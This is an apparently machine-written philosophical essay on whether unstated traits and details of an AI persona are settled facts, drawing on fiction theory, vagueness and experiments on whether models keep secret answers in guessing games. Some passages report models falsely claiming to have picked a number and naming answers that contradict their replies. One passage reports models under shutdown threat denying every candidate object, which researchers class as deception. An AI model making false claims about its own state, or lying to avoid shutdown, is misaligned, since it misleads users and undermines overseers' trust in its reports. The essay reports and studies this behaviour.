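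The argument depends on how certain English sentences sound to the two philosophers. They conclude only that if we are not systematically mistaken about which attitudes make sense, then stories contain all these hidden facts. But a simpler explanation may be that viewers speak as if they had been in the room with Bud and had looked away before the coin landed. People in that position would not know the result, but they would wonder about it, hope for heads and give heads a probability of 50 per cent. This make-believe would explain why the sentences sound right even if the story contains no result.

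This explanation fits the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that what is true in a story is whatever its audience should imagine. *Incomplete fictions and Imagination* points out that, on this theory, we should imagine what is true in the story and not what is false, but it is less clear what attitude we should take to claims that are neither. One possibility is that we should wonder about them as part of the game of make-believe.

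### A coin that nobody tossed

Blumberg and Holguín find more support in a comparison with a real coin. Suppose that a fair coin called Flippy existed briefly in 2010 and nobody ever tossed it. We cannot know whether it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, but we can wonder, and we can give heads a probability of 50 per cent. The other judgments about Flippy also match those about the coin in *JAG*.

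A theory of conditionals that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 can explain this. To evaluate "If A had happened, C would have happened", the theory uses a function that picks out one world where A happens. The conditional is true if C also happens there. Since C either happens in that world or doesn't, one of these two conditionals must be true:

- If A had happened, C would have happened.
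- If A had happened, C would not have happened.

This principle is called conditional excluded middle. A pair of sentences that the linguist James Higginbotham discussed supports it: "Every student would have failed if he had goofed off" and "No student would have passed if he had goofed off". They seem to mean the same thing. The principle explains why, because it implies that a student who would not have passed would have failed. Without it, there might be a student who would not definitely have passed or definitely have failed, and then only the second sentence would be true.

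Fiction has similar pairs. "Every character in *The Breakfast Club* failed the test" seems equivalent to "No character in *The Breakfast Club* passed the test". The make-believe explanation is less convincing here, since someone talking about a film's characters is no longer speaking as if she were one of them.

Blumberg and Holguín therefore propose that a claim is true in a story if it would have been true had all the story's settled facts held in the real world. To decide whether Nora has a brother, we would have to ask whether a real ship's cook from Hull who matched everything settled about Nora would have had one.

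The model's answers may be a poor guide to whether Nora has a brother. Blumberg and Holguín reason that a fair coin in a story has a 50 per cent chance of heads because it is fair in the story, regardless of which outcome the writers would probably have chosen. Suppose 75 per cent of British women of Nora's age have a brother, and nothing else about her is relevant. Someone who reasons the same way about Nora should then be 75 per cent confident that she has a brother, but only 68 per cent confident that she will say so when asked.

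### Arbitrary selection

If a single world represents the story of *JAG*, what determines whether the coin landed heads or tails in it? Stalnaker's theory favours worlds more similar to the real one, but similarity doesn't settle how a fair coin lands. Blumberg and Holguín are willing to accept that the selection is arbitrary in such cases. Nobody makes the selection, and nothing explains its result. They admit that this takes some getting used to.

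Arbitrariness explains why we can't know the outcome. Everything we could learn about the story is compatible with either outcome, so we could find out which one is true only from direct evidence, such as an oracle's word.

Applying this view to Nora gives the arbitrary-fact reading of a persona. Either she has a brother or she doesn't, and the company's description, the weights and the English language don't determine which. If she has one, she is wrong about her own family in 32 of the 100 conversations. Otherwise, she is wrong in the other 68.

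Not every detail is open in this way. If the company's instructions said that Nora was an only child, it would be settled that she had no brother. The weights might also settle some details, much as an author's unwritten intentions do. If the model would say in practically every conversation that Nora has a brother called Tom, then Tom is arguably part of the character even before anyone has asked about him. A rate of 68 per cent seems too low for this. The threshold is vague, so the puzzle about where caution ends would arise again for "settled by the weights".

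An author can also write a gap into the story. Blumberg and Holguín imagine a novel by Borges about a cube that is red but "neither scarlet nor not scarlet". They doubt that an author would normally mean this literally, but they would be willing to restrict fictional excluded middle to stories without such gaps if one did. A developer could likewise tell a model that there is no fact about which flower its persona likes best. The arbitrary-fact reading would then not apply to that detail, even if the persona always named the rose.

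### Coins and bald men

Stalnaker suggested that it is vague which function we use to evaluate conditionals. An epistemicist could then treat the untossed coin like any other case of vagueness. On this view, the way people use "would" picks out exactly one function, but we cannot know which. Blumberg and Holguín reject this because they think vague claims behave differently from claims about the coin. For example, they judge that if George is a borderline case of baldness and we know all about his hair, it sounds wrong to say "I wonder whether George is bald."

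| Does the sentence make sense? | The coin in *JAG* | Flippy | George's baldness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know whether... | No | No | No |
| I'm sure that... | No | No | No |
| I think that... (for coins biased towards heads) | Yes | Yes | No |
| There is a certain probability that... | Yes | Yes | No |
| I wonder whether... | Yes | Yes | No |
| I hope that... | Yes | Yes | No |
| I wish that... | No | No | No |

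They add a test that the philosopher Jeremy Goodman suggested. If someone asks whether George is bald, we can answer "Yes and no". It would be bizarre to give that answer when asked whether Flippy would have landed heads or whether Holmes has an even number of hairs.

The last column is controversial. Blumberg and Holguín note that Andrew Bacon accepts probabilities for vague claims, and that Jack Spencer thinks we can hope that some of them are true. An epistemicist who is 45 per cent confident that a persona is cautious will side with Bacon. The "yes and no" test does not depend on a theory of confidence, so it is better evidence that the two kinds of case differ.

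### Trying the test on Nora

Blumberg and Holguín do not discuss AI, but we can try their sentences on a persona. For a fair comparison, the speaker must know everything relevant, as we do with George. Suppose the speaker is an engineer who has read Nora's description and can calculate the probability of each of her answers. The engineer knows that Nora has a 68 per cent chance of saying she has a brother, and the same chance of saying she prefers to play it safe.

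"I wonder whether Nora has a brother" sounds acceptable from the engineer, at least if she has grown fond of the character. "I wonder whether Nora is cautious" sounds odd, because the engineer already knows how Nora answers, and it is hard to see what else she could be wondering about. "Yes and no" is a good reply to a colleague who asks whether Nora is cautious, but a bad reply to one who asks whether Nora has a brother. By this test, unasked details are like the coins, and graded traits are like baldness. That it sounds odd to wonder whether Nora is cautious also fits Dorr's view that our reluctance to answer questions about borderline cases does not come from ignorance.

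However, the engineer may really be wondering what Nora will say. If the company had closed the service and deleted the weights, there would be no future reply to wonder about. "I wonder whether Nora had a brother" would still make sense, as it might for a character in a cancelled series. But "we never decided" would seem a better answer than "we'll never know". This suggests that some of our curiosity about a persona is curiosity about its next reply, which we can have without believing in a hidden fact.

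A single question can also be open in both ways. Nora's description doesn't give her height, so we can wonder whether she is tall. If the company then makes her 5 feet 7 inches, anyone who still hesitates to call her tall is unsure whether the word "tall" applies to someone of that height.

### How this differs from Williamson's view

Williamson describes borderline cases as unavoidable ignorance "for a special sort of reason", which is that a vague word's boundary can shift with small changes in how people use the word. That reason does not apply to whether Nora has a full brother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in an absolute borderline case the question itself is incomplete, but "Does Nora have a brother?" is not incomplete in that way.

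The two views also differ on the role of the weights. On the sharp-boundary reading, two identical copies of Nora must either both be cautious or both fail to be cautious. On the arbitrary-fact reading, one copy could have a brother while the other is an only child, even if they share the same description and weights. The arbitrary-fact reading is closer to Sorensen's idea of truths that nothing makes true. But Sorensen thinks that not even God could know the truth about a borderline case, whereas Blumberg and Holguín allow that an oracle could tell us how the coin landed.

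Williamson's argument for bivalence does little to support the arbitrary-fact reading. Lewis can accept that every statement about a story is either true or false and still say that "In the story, Nora has a brother" and "In the story, Nora has no brother" are both false. Ruling this out requires principle (N), which is supported by judgments about fiction and conditionals, not by the logic of vagueness.

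### Does the first answer reveal the detail or create it?

More than a decade after *JAG* ended, its two main characters returned in another series, *NCIS: Los Angeles*. Blumberg and Holguín cite a *Country Living* headline promising that the new series would "finally reveal" who won the coin toss. The word "reveal" suggests that the result already existed. But if the original writers never chose a result, the later writers were free to pick either one.

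Suppose the writers picked heads. If there was already an arbitrary fact about how the coin landed, it had an even chance of being tails, in which case the new series changed the result instead of revealing it. The writers could not have checked which it did. It is simpler to say that they created the result, and this explains just as well why viewers can now say that they know it.

Later instalments can even overturn settled facts. The blog Aesthetics for Birds discusses a reader who says "Holmes is dead" between 1893, when Doyle killed him off, and 1903, when Doyle brought him back. The stories she had read clearly indicated that he was dead, and Doyle had meant the death to be final. Blumberg and Holguín consider a similar change in the series *Breaking Bad*, whose creator planned to kill off Jesse Pinkman in the first season and then decided to keep him. They suggest we could understand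 such changes as creating two versions of the story with different facts, or we could say there is one story whose facts change over time, and we normally mean the latest.

For a persona, only the first of these options works well. Nora's 100 conversations could all take place at once, so none of them is the latest version. If each first answer created a fact about a single Nora shared by all users, she would both have a brother and not have one. But if every conversation is a separate version of her story, she can have a brother in 68 versions and none in the other 32. Whether the character common to all the versions has a brother is then unsettled. Within each version, the first answer stays in the context and influences later replies, so Nora's later talk of her brother Tom is no evidence that he was part of the story before the user asked.

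What Nora would have said is a separate question. In Stalnaker's theory, if A actually happens, the selected world is the actual one. So if a user asks about a brother and Nora says yes, it was true of that conversation that she would say yes if asked, and her answer reveals that fact. The fact may not even be arbitrary, because the program's seed may already have settled the answer. But it is a fact about one conversation and one run of a program, and it doesn't tell us whether the character had a brother before anyone asked.

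### Are personas fictional characters?

So far we have treated Nora like a character in a novel. Mallory (2023) defends this treatment in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Many theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the machine doesn't intend to communicate and follows no conventions. Mallory accepts this for the chatbots of the time, but says users who find meaning in the output need not be deluded. In Mallory's view, they are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character.

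Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It played a therapist called DOCTOR, largely by turning patients' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet soon after she began typing to DOCTOR she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as evidence that a simple program could induce "delusional thinking". Mallory compares her to someone who cries at a character's death in the theatre. He argues that if she had really believed DOCTOR was a person, she should have worried about switching off the computer at night.

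In Walton's theory, which Mallory adopts, a prop is a real object whose properties help to determine what is true in the game. Baker Street is a prop in the Holmes stories. The real street is near Regent's Park, so Holmes's home is too, whether or not Doyle says so. Props can therefore generate truths that no author thought of, but whether they generate one about Nora's brother depends on what the prop is. If it is the text on the screen, there is nothing yet to imagine about a brother, because no text mentions one. If the prop is the model, users could adopt the rule that Nora has whatever family she would most often claim to have. She would then have a brother, but the weights would determine this, so it would not be an arbitrary fact.

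Mallory treats both the text and the model as props, but he doesn't propose a rule based on the weights, and users do not seem to follow one. He also says that the theory of make-believe does not need worlds that make fictional claims true, so fictionalism about chatbots can be right even if the arbitrary-fact reading is wrong. The character's identity raises another problem for a rule based on the weights. Mallory thinks that Siri has remained the same character while its software has changed. If a new model would usually deny that Nora had a brother, then under the rule an update would remove him even though no one had ever mentioned him.

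Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, deny that such characters are a kind of fictional character. They argue that many of these characters plausibly have minds, in the sense that attributing beliefs and desires to them best predicts what happens in a conversation. They adopt Daniel Dennett's view that a mental state is real if it belongs to a pattern that makes prediction more efficient in this way.

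Keeling and Street explain how an AI character differs from a fictional one by imagining Roberta, who plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. We can predict the Queen's behaviour at least as well from Roberta's own desires and her beliefs about the Queen as from the Queen's desires, so we don't need to count the Queen as a second mind. Keeling and Street think there is usually no such player behind an AI character, because the model lacks a unified psychology of its own. They also contrast these characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who separately tried to predict Wilson's moods would have no reason to agree, whereas two users can check their predictions about a persona against its replies.

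If Keeling and Street are right, the question about Nora's brother changes, because a real but artificial mind has no brother, whatever it says about its family. Nora could still really believe that she has one, but she would be wrong. Her life in Hull might also be fictional, even if the mind describing it is real.

Preferences are different, because an artificial mind could really have them. But Keeling and Street say that a character that exists only as a possibility in the weights is a "merely potential" mind, and becomes actual only when a conversation brings out its dispositions. They also doubt that a thin character, such as one created by the instruction "You are a pirate", has enough psychology for talk of its beliefs and desires to add anything. On this view, Nora could have a favourite flower before anyone asks, provided that the preference already helps to predict what she does,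 such as repeatedly bringing the conversation back to roses. If nothing in the conversation has depended on such a preference, and her answer could still be either roses or lilies, there is no pattern yet for her first answer to reveal.

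## Can a persona hold an answer in mind that it has not written down?

Suppose Nora tells a user, "I'm thinking of a flower. Guess which one." A person who says this has normally chosen a flower, and will name the same one however the game goes. Nora's eventual answer might likewise reveal a choice she had already made, or she might choose only when she answers. Researchers have used guessing games like this to find out which happens.

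### Twenty questions without an object

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that a model in the first player's role makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones, rather than choosing an object and sticking to it. They describe the objects that still fit as "in superposition", a physics term they use for a probability distribution over the possibilities. Each new answer rules out some of the objects.

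They suggest a test that works on any service that lets users regenerate a reply. The user gives up guessing, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the model's reply. Sometimes the model names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Someone who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, turned the idea into a classroom exercise. In one game, after Gemini 2.5 Flash had said that its object was man-made, a user asked it 16 times from the same point in the conversation whether the object was relatively small. It said yes 14 times and no twice. The game that followed a yes ended with a lamp, and the one that followed a no ended with a car. Teachers who tried the exercise often assumed that the model picks an object at the beginning and asked how it decides which one.

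Tufino compares the exercise to a party game that the physicist John Wheeler liked to describe. The players who answer the questions agree not to choose a word, and each reply only has to fit the replies before it. In *Law Without Law*, Wheeler (1983) uses this "surprise version" to illustrate his view that what we find in quantum physics depends on the question we ask. He also denies that any "hidden variable" determines the outcome of a quantum measurement in advance. A language model does have something like a hidden variable in its seed, which together with the questions determines the final object. But the seed is not a secret object, since the same seed could lead to a lamp after one series of questions and a car after another.

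Shanahan and colleagues use the object in twenty questions as an analogy for the character, which they think a model also narrows down as the conversation goes on. They were writing mainly about models that had not yet had the training that gives an assistant its personality. That training may leave far fewer roles open, in which case an assistant's character is more settled than the analogy suggests.

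### Where could a secret be?

A persona can hold a secret only if something in the system can store it. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a secret could be stored. The weights are the same in every conversation, so they cannot record a choice that Nora makes in one conversation but not in another. The transcript can record the choice, but the user can then read it.

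Another place an unspoken choice might be stored is the cache, which holds intermediate results from the model's calculations on earlier text so that servers don't have to repeat them. These results depend only on the weights and the text, so two conversations with the same text have the same cache, apart from rounding errors. If Nora had settled on a rose in one conversation and a lily in the other without writing either word, the cache would contain no trace of the difference.

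The cache could still contain a leaning produced by the text itself, but that leaning would be the same in both conversations. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) looked for a related leaning by giving models two documents that supported different answers, then searching the models' internal states for signs of which document they would follow. In a Qwen model, the experimenters could read the choice almost perfectly while the answer was forming, but much less well at the end of the question. A leaning that appears only as the model starts to answer would not help Nora keep a flower in mind for ten turns.

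A more promising place for a persona to keep the name of its flower is the hidden reasoning that many models write out but the user never sees. But services often delete this reasoning after each turn, and the model may then contradict it. In November 2025, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*) asked Gemini 3 to think of a word for Hangman, a game in which one player guesses the letters of another's secret word. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". When they asked whether the word contained an A, the model reasoned that its word was "JUNGLE" and answered no.

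Some newer services keep a model's reasoning from one turn to the next. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models do this by default, and OpenAI lets developers choose it. A persona on such a service can keep a secret for a whole game, as long as the model writes the secret in its reasoning.

The last candidate is memory stored outside the model, which a program reads back into the context. ChatGPT's long-term memory is an example, but its designers meant it to hold facts about the user, who can inspect it. A developer could instead give the model a private notepad.

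A secret in a notepad or in saved reasoning is still written down, just where the user cannot see it. The harder case is a persona with neither, whose replies depend entirely on the weights and the visible conversation.

### A proof about Hangman

Baldelli and colleagues prove a theorem about such personas. They consider an agent whose reply at turn t comes from a probability distribution

π(reply | H, x),

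where H is the visible conversation up to that point and x is the user's latest message. The agent has to host a game with a secret, and they define two things we would want from it.

- *Hidden-state consistency*: there is one fixed secret, and every reply is the one that the rules require for that secret.
- *Public underdetermination*: until the rules leave only one possible secret, the visible conversation fits at least one other secret too.

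The theorem states that no agent of this kind can guarantee both. The proof is short, and we can follow it with two words of six letters:

1. Suppose that the visible conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle".
2. The user asks whether the word contains an A. If the secret is "planet", the rules require a yes. If it is "puzzle", they require a no.
3. The agent's reply depends only on the conversation and the question, and these are the same whichever word is the secret. The probability of a yes is therefore also the same.
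4. That probability would have to be 1 for "planet" and 0 for "puzzle", which is impossible.

Random replies do not help, because an agent that says yes half the time gives the wrong reply half the time, whichever word is the secret.

### The fork test

Baldelli and colleagues tested real models with a fork test, which copies a conversation at one point and questions each copy separately. A program played four turns of Hangman with the model and then made the copies. In one copy, it asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the other five, it asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five candidates fitted the game so far, and one was the word the model had revealed in the first copy. The model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other four, and had not given the word away earlier.

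They ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory. Besides Hangman, they used a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and answers a trainee doctor's questions. In the most successful design with private memory, a separate step rewrote a private note after every turn, and the model read the note before its next reply.

| Share of games in which the model passed | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
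|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, visible conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, with a private note | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Diagnosis, visible conversation only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Diagnosis, with a private note | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

Changing when the program made the copies mattered little. In Hangman, the plain version of GPT-OSS 120B still passed in no more than 18 per cent of games when the program made them at turn 2, 6 or 8 instead.

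But having somewhere to write is not enough. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve what is said in a conversation, scored from 0 to 14 per cent in Hangman, no better than the plain models. They kept facts such as which letters the user had guessed, but not the secret, because the model had never stated one. When the model decided whether to rewrite its private note, Hangman scores ranged from 12 to 78 per cent. In the medical exercise, Qwen3 32B did badly even with the note, and the plain version often told the trainee the diagnosis.

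Plain models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B typically answered no to every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another copy. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B more often answered yes to several, which looked like agreeableness. We would not expect either pattern from a host that had chosen a word and simply misremembered it.

### The host that always picks "planet"

The theorem is narrower than it looks. A model's weights could make it play every game of Hangman as if the word were "planet". The model would have no private memory, and its replies would depend only on the visible conversation. Yet the secret would be fixed, every reply would be correct for it, and a user who didn't know about this habit couldn't tell which of the words that fit was the secret. Such a model seems to meet both of the conditions that, according to the theorem, are incompatible.

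The proof does not apply to this model because step 3 assumes that the secret could have been either word. A host that always picks "planet" could not have had "puzzle" as its secret. The proof therefore shows that an agent without private memory cannot have a secret that differs between two conversations with the same visible text. Baldelli and colleagues might reply that a host that always has the same word hasn't privately chosen one, since their definition of the task includes a private choice at the start. That is a reasonable use of "choose", but a persona could then have a definite answer in mind without having chosen it.

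The secret could vary from game to game if it depended on the model's opening words. A model might use "planet" whenever its first message began "Let's play!" and "puzzle" whenever it began "Ready when you are". Sampling would select the greeting, which would determine the word, and no user would know the code. In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which the model encodes its object in the visible dialogue. Two conversations with identical text would still have the same secret, as the proof requires.

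Whether or not real models take either of these routes, they produce some answers more often than others. When Baldelli and colleagues counted the words that models revealed in Hangman, the most common were "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B, "python" for GPT-OSS 20B, "elephant" for Qwen3 32B and "apple" for Qwen3 235B. The preference for "planet" was the strongest. In the medical exercise, both of the larger models often named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease.

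The plain version of GPT-OSS 120B passed 12 per cent of the fork tests, but it should have passed nearly all of them if it had been playing every game with "planet". One reason may be that it did not favour "planet" that strongly. The count does not separate plain models from those with memory, and one of the private notes that the paper reproduces for this model contains "puzzle". The other reason is that a model can favour one word when asked to name the secret and still say yes to another. It could reveal "planet" in every copy but answer yes to "Is the secret word 'puzzle'?" because the user seems to be on the right track. These models' favourite words did not control every answer that depended on the secret, as a secret word should.

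### A host that decides as it goes

Kocakir and Ugurdag ask how well a host could do without a secret. They use Bulls and Cows, in which the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a computer to check them all after every answer.

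Their best host without a secret is one they call the superposition host. At each turn it finds all the numbers that fit its answers so far, picks one at random, scores the guess against that number and then discards it. It never contradicts itself, because at least one number always fits all its answers.

The superposition host's games have exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host who picks a number at random and keeps it. Suppose that 60 numbers still fit, and that 20 of them would give the next guess a score of two digits in the right place. The honest host's number is equally likely to be any of the 60, so the probability of that score is one in three. The superposition host picks one of the same 60 at random, which gives the same probability. This holds at every turn, so any given game is as likely with one host as with the other. In 300 simulated games with each host,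 the player needed an average of 5.92 guesses in both cases.

The hosts still differ in what would have happened if the player had guessed differently. If we go back to the third turn and change the guess, the honest host's number stays the same, but the superposition host may end up with a different one. The player never sees this difference because an ordinary game follows only one path. A fork test can detect it by comparing several paths.

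Some benchmarks therefore cannot test whether a model has committed to an answer. In the twenty questions task of *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model loses if it contradicts its earlier answers, and otherwise the game continues until the user makes a final guess. A model that never settled on an object but always kept its replies consistent would never lose. The task still measures how well a model keeps track of a conversation.

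If a model contradicts itself about an object it was asked to think of, that is not good evidence that it had no object in mind. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to think of an object and then answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of familiar things. GPT-4o got through only 13.5 per cent of games without contradicting itself. But when they told it the object at every step, the figure rose only to 21 per cent. Even a model that has been told the object can get a comparison wrong, such as whether an elephant is heavier than a refrigerator, because it doesn't recall the relevant fact or fails to apply it.

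A host can also use its freedom against the player. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that always gives the score that rules out the fewest numbers. It never contradicted itself, but the player needed 8.37 guesses on average, 41 per cent more than with an honest host.

### "I have picked a number"

Real assistants fall well short of the superposition host, because they would have to work out which numbers still fit before every reply. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, a host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79 per cent of games. A host that took account of them on 95 per cent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 per cent.

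On 26 November 2026 they played five games with ChatGPT Voice, using a program that chose each guess from the numbers that still fitted all of ChatGPT's answers. In every game, ChatGPT said at the start that it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the program guessed 73685, ChatGPT said that two digits were in the right place. ChatGPT was asked for its number at the end of each game. In four games it named a number that contradicted at least four of its own answers, and in the other it said that it had forgotten.

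Kocakir and Ugurdag consider "I have picked a number" a false statement about the assistant's own state, even if unintentional, when no number exists anywhere in the system. They think that admitting to having forgotten the number is better than inventing one, but that the admission comes too late, because the user has spent a whole game looking for something that never existed. The assistant should say before the first guess that it has no number.

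"Role-play" is a fair description of what the model is doing when it claims to have an answer in mind, but a poor defence of what it tells the user. ChatGPT used the term when Baldelli and colleagues pressed it about its Hangman word, replying that its claim to be thinking of one was "role-play, not an actual stored state". In the terms of Mallory's fictionalism, the host is a character in a game of make-believe, and it may be true in the game that the character has picked a number. But people who play a guessing game are not usually pretending that there is something to guess. The host's claim to have picked something would be false even from a perfect superposition host, whose players lose nothing by believing it, and players cannot tell that host from the one that stretches out the game.

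The researchers had told ChatGPT to admit that it did not have a word if it could not see one in the conversation. Its admission was correct, but the model generated it in response to that message rather than recalling what had happened at the start. We know the admission was correct because we know how the system works.

When a persona says that a number has been chosen for a guessing game, developers can make that claim true. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a separate program should pick the number, keep it where the model cannot read it, and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the program would publish a code calculated from the number and a random key. The code does not reveal the number, but at the end the user can check that the number and key produce the same code, which shows that nobody changed the number during the game.

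A false reply about a model's choice is more serious if the model has written that choice down. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models state their selected object in every reply, alongside a yes or a no. They then copied the conversation and asked each copy about a different object. Without any threat, none of the three models denied all the objects. When the instructions said that losing would get the model shut down immediately, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42 per cent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 27 per cent, while GPT-4o never did. The researchers classify these denials as deception, but their measure counts only the yes and no replies, so it would also include a copy that switched to a different object and then truthfully denied the old one.

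Rejecting every candidate word means something different when no word has been written down. GPT-OSS 20B often did this in the Hangman tests without being threatened. If the host has no secret word, answering no to "Is the secret word 'planet'?" is closer to the truth than answering yes.

### When should two copies agree?

Suppose that Nora has told a user that she is thinking of a flower, and that we copy the conversation at that point and ask each copy to name it. If she has not settled on one, her answer might be a rose with a probability of 50 per cent, a lily with 30 per cent and a daisy with 20 per cent. The probability that two copies give the same answer is then

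0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

If she has settled on a flower, remembers it and answers honestly, the copies will agree every time. So if two copies disagree, that is strong evidence that she has no settled flower. Agreement is weaker evidence that she has one, because two uncommitted copies would also agree more than a third of the time. Using ten copies makes the test much stronger, since uncommitted copies would all agree only about once in a thousand tries.

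But copies can also agree because one answer is much more likely than the others. If each copy has a 98 per cent chance of answering "rose", two copies will agree about 96 per cent of the time, even though each produces its answer afresh. We would need about 150 copies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one other flower. A low temperature has a similar effect, because it makes the most likely answer even more likely.

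We can tell favourites from private choices by comparing copies of one conversation, which must include any private notes, with separate conversations that have the same visible text but their own notes.

| How Nora gets her answer | Two copies of one conversation agree | Two conversations with the same visible text agree |
|---|---|---|
| Afresh each time, at 50%, 30% and 20% | 38% | 38% |
| From a private note, chosen with the same probabilities | 100% | 38% |
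| Afresh each time, with a 98% favourite | 96% | 96% |
| Always a rose, because of the weights | 100% | 100% |

The two columns differ only when there is a private note. Without one, a copy of a conversation is no different from another conversation with the same text, so the figures have to match.

Huang and colleagues told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. One version of GPT-4o strongly favoured 7, saying yes to it about 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 90 per cent at temperature 0.1. Their main measure was the sum of the yes rates for all ten numbers. If a model always has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, this sum must be 1. Seven of the models said no to every number in every trial, so their sum was 0.

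The GPT-4o version with the preference for 7 scored 1.085, close to what an honest player would score. But it scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the good result for ten numbers looks like a coincidence. Even a score of exactly 1 would not show that a model had a number in mind, because a model that chose afresh each time, with a 60 per cent probability for 7 and 40 per cent for the other numbers combined, would also score 1. The sum can therefore only expose some of the models that have no number in mind.

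Researchers can also test for a commitment by forking the same game at several points. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers. After every question, they made a copy of the conversation and asked the model there which number it had chosen. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, so that random sampling would not explain any changes. GPT-4o's answer changed on about 43 per cent of turns, and at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden goal drifts during the conversation.

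*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that the model had made no hidden choice that could drift. In a version of the experiment with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, the models were told to choose one of ten numbers secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state every time, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When questioned later, the models gave answers spread over all ten options. Asking at different points added different text, which shifted the probabilities and made the model appear to change its mind. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.

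The same models kept to a secret number when the instructions stated it. They gave that number about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. Shkolnikov also sampled a number from the model and put it into the conversation. Later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time. When asked why they had chosen it, the models gave reasons that fitted the number, although it had come from a random draw.

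Nora says she has a brother in 68 per cent of conversations, so two copies would agree about 56 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues' score estimates this probability. Without private notes, Nora cannot have a brother in mind in one conversation and none in another when the visible text is the same. Someone could still insist that she has a brother as an arbitrary fact that nothing in the weights selects, but she would not be reporting that fact when she answered, because nothing connects her answers to it.

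Nora's caution is different, because it does not have to be a secret she stores during a conversation. Copies could share one underlying state and still give different answers about whether Nora is cautious, so their disagreement does not rule out the latent-state reading.

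## Do repeated and reworded questions reveal one underlying trait?

On the latent-state reading, the persona that says yes 68 times in 100 has one settled attitude to risk, and sampling adds noise to its answers. Asking the same question another thousand times could not confirm this, because a verbal habit with no attitude behind it could also produce a rate of 68 per cent. Asking several questions makes the reading testable, because if one state produces all the answers, the answers to some questions should predict the answers to others, even when the wording changes or the question is about what to do.

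Statisticians call such a state a latent variable, a quantity they cannot observe but infer from how observable quantities vary together. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether a latent variable underlies voters' unstable survey answers.

### Voters who change their answers

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same American voters the same questions. One question was whether private businessmen, rather than the government, should handle things like electrical power and housing. Kuklinski and Peyton (2007), in *Belief Systems and Political Decision Making*, explain that the political scientist Philip Converse focused on this question because nobody was debating the issue in those years, so people with real opinions had no reason to change them. Only about 20 per cent of those who answered held a stable view across all three interviews. Converse concluded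 in 1964 that most of the others had no attitude and had picked an answer to oblige the interviewer.

Converse's model divides the public into people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random each time. Smith (1981) sets out two of its predictions in *Nonattitudes*. The first is that answers four years apart will agree as often as answers two years apart, because nobody is changing their mind. The second is that among people who switched sides between the first and second interviews, the second answer will not help predict the third. Both predictions held almost perfectly for power and housing, and less well for other issues.

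Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argues instead that voters have real attitudes, but that the questions and answer categories are vague, so one attitude can lead to different answers. Someone who wants public electricity and private housing might agree one year that both should be left to businessmen and disagree two years later without having changed her mind. Achen estimated the size of the error this causes and concluded that it explains nearly all the inconsistency in the interviews.

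The two accounts are hard to tell apart. For example, a question might have two equally popular answers. In a simple version of Converse's account, 20 per cent of people have a fixed opinion on it and the rest answer at random. In a simple version of Achen's, everyone has an opinion and reports it correctly about 72 per cent of the time.

| Number of interviews | Same answer every time, if 20% have opinions and the rest guess | Same answer every time, if all have opinions and report them correctly 72% of the time |
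|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 30% | 28% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

With three interviews, both versions give identical figures and predict that people who switched sides will divide evenly the next time. Only a long series of interviews can distinguish them. Voters would remember their earlier answers long before the tenth interview, but a persona starts each new conversation without that memory, so a researcher could ask it 100 different questions ten times each. Unanimous answers to some questions and even splits on the rest would fit Converse's account, while a similar lean on every question would fit Achen's. Even then, a lean might not reflect an attitude, because a persona with no view about risk could still favor "yes" if that was the more common reply in the text the model learned from.

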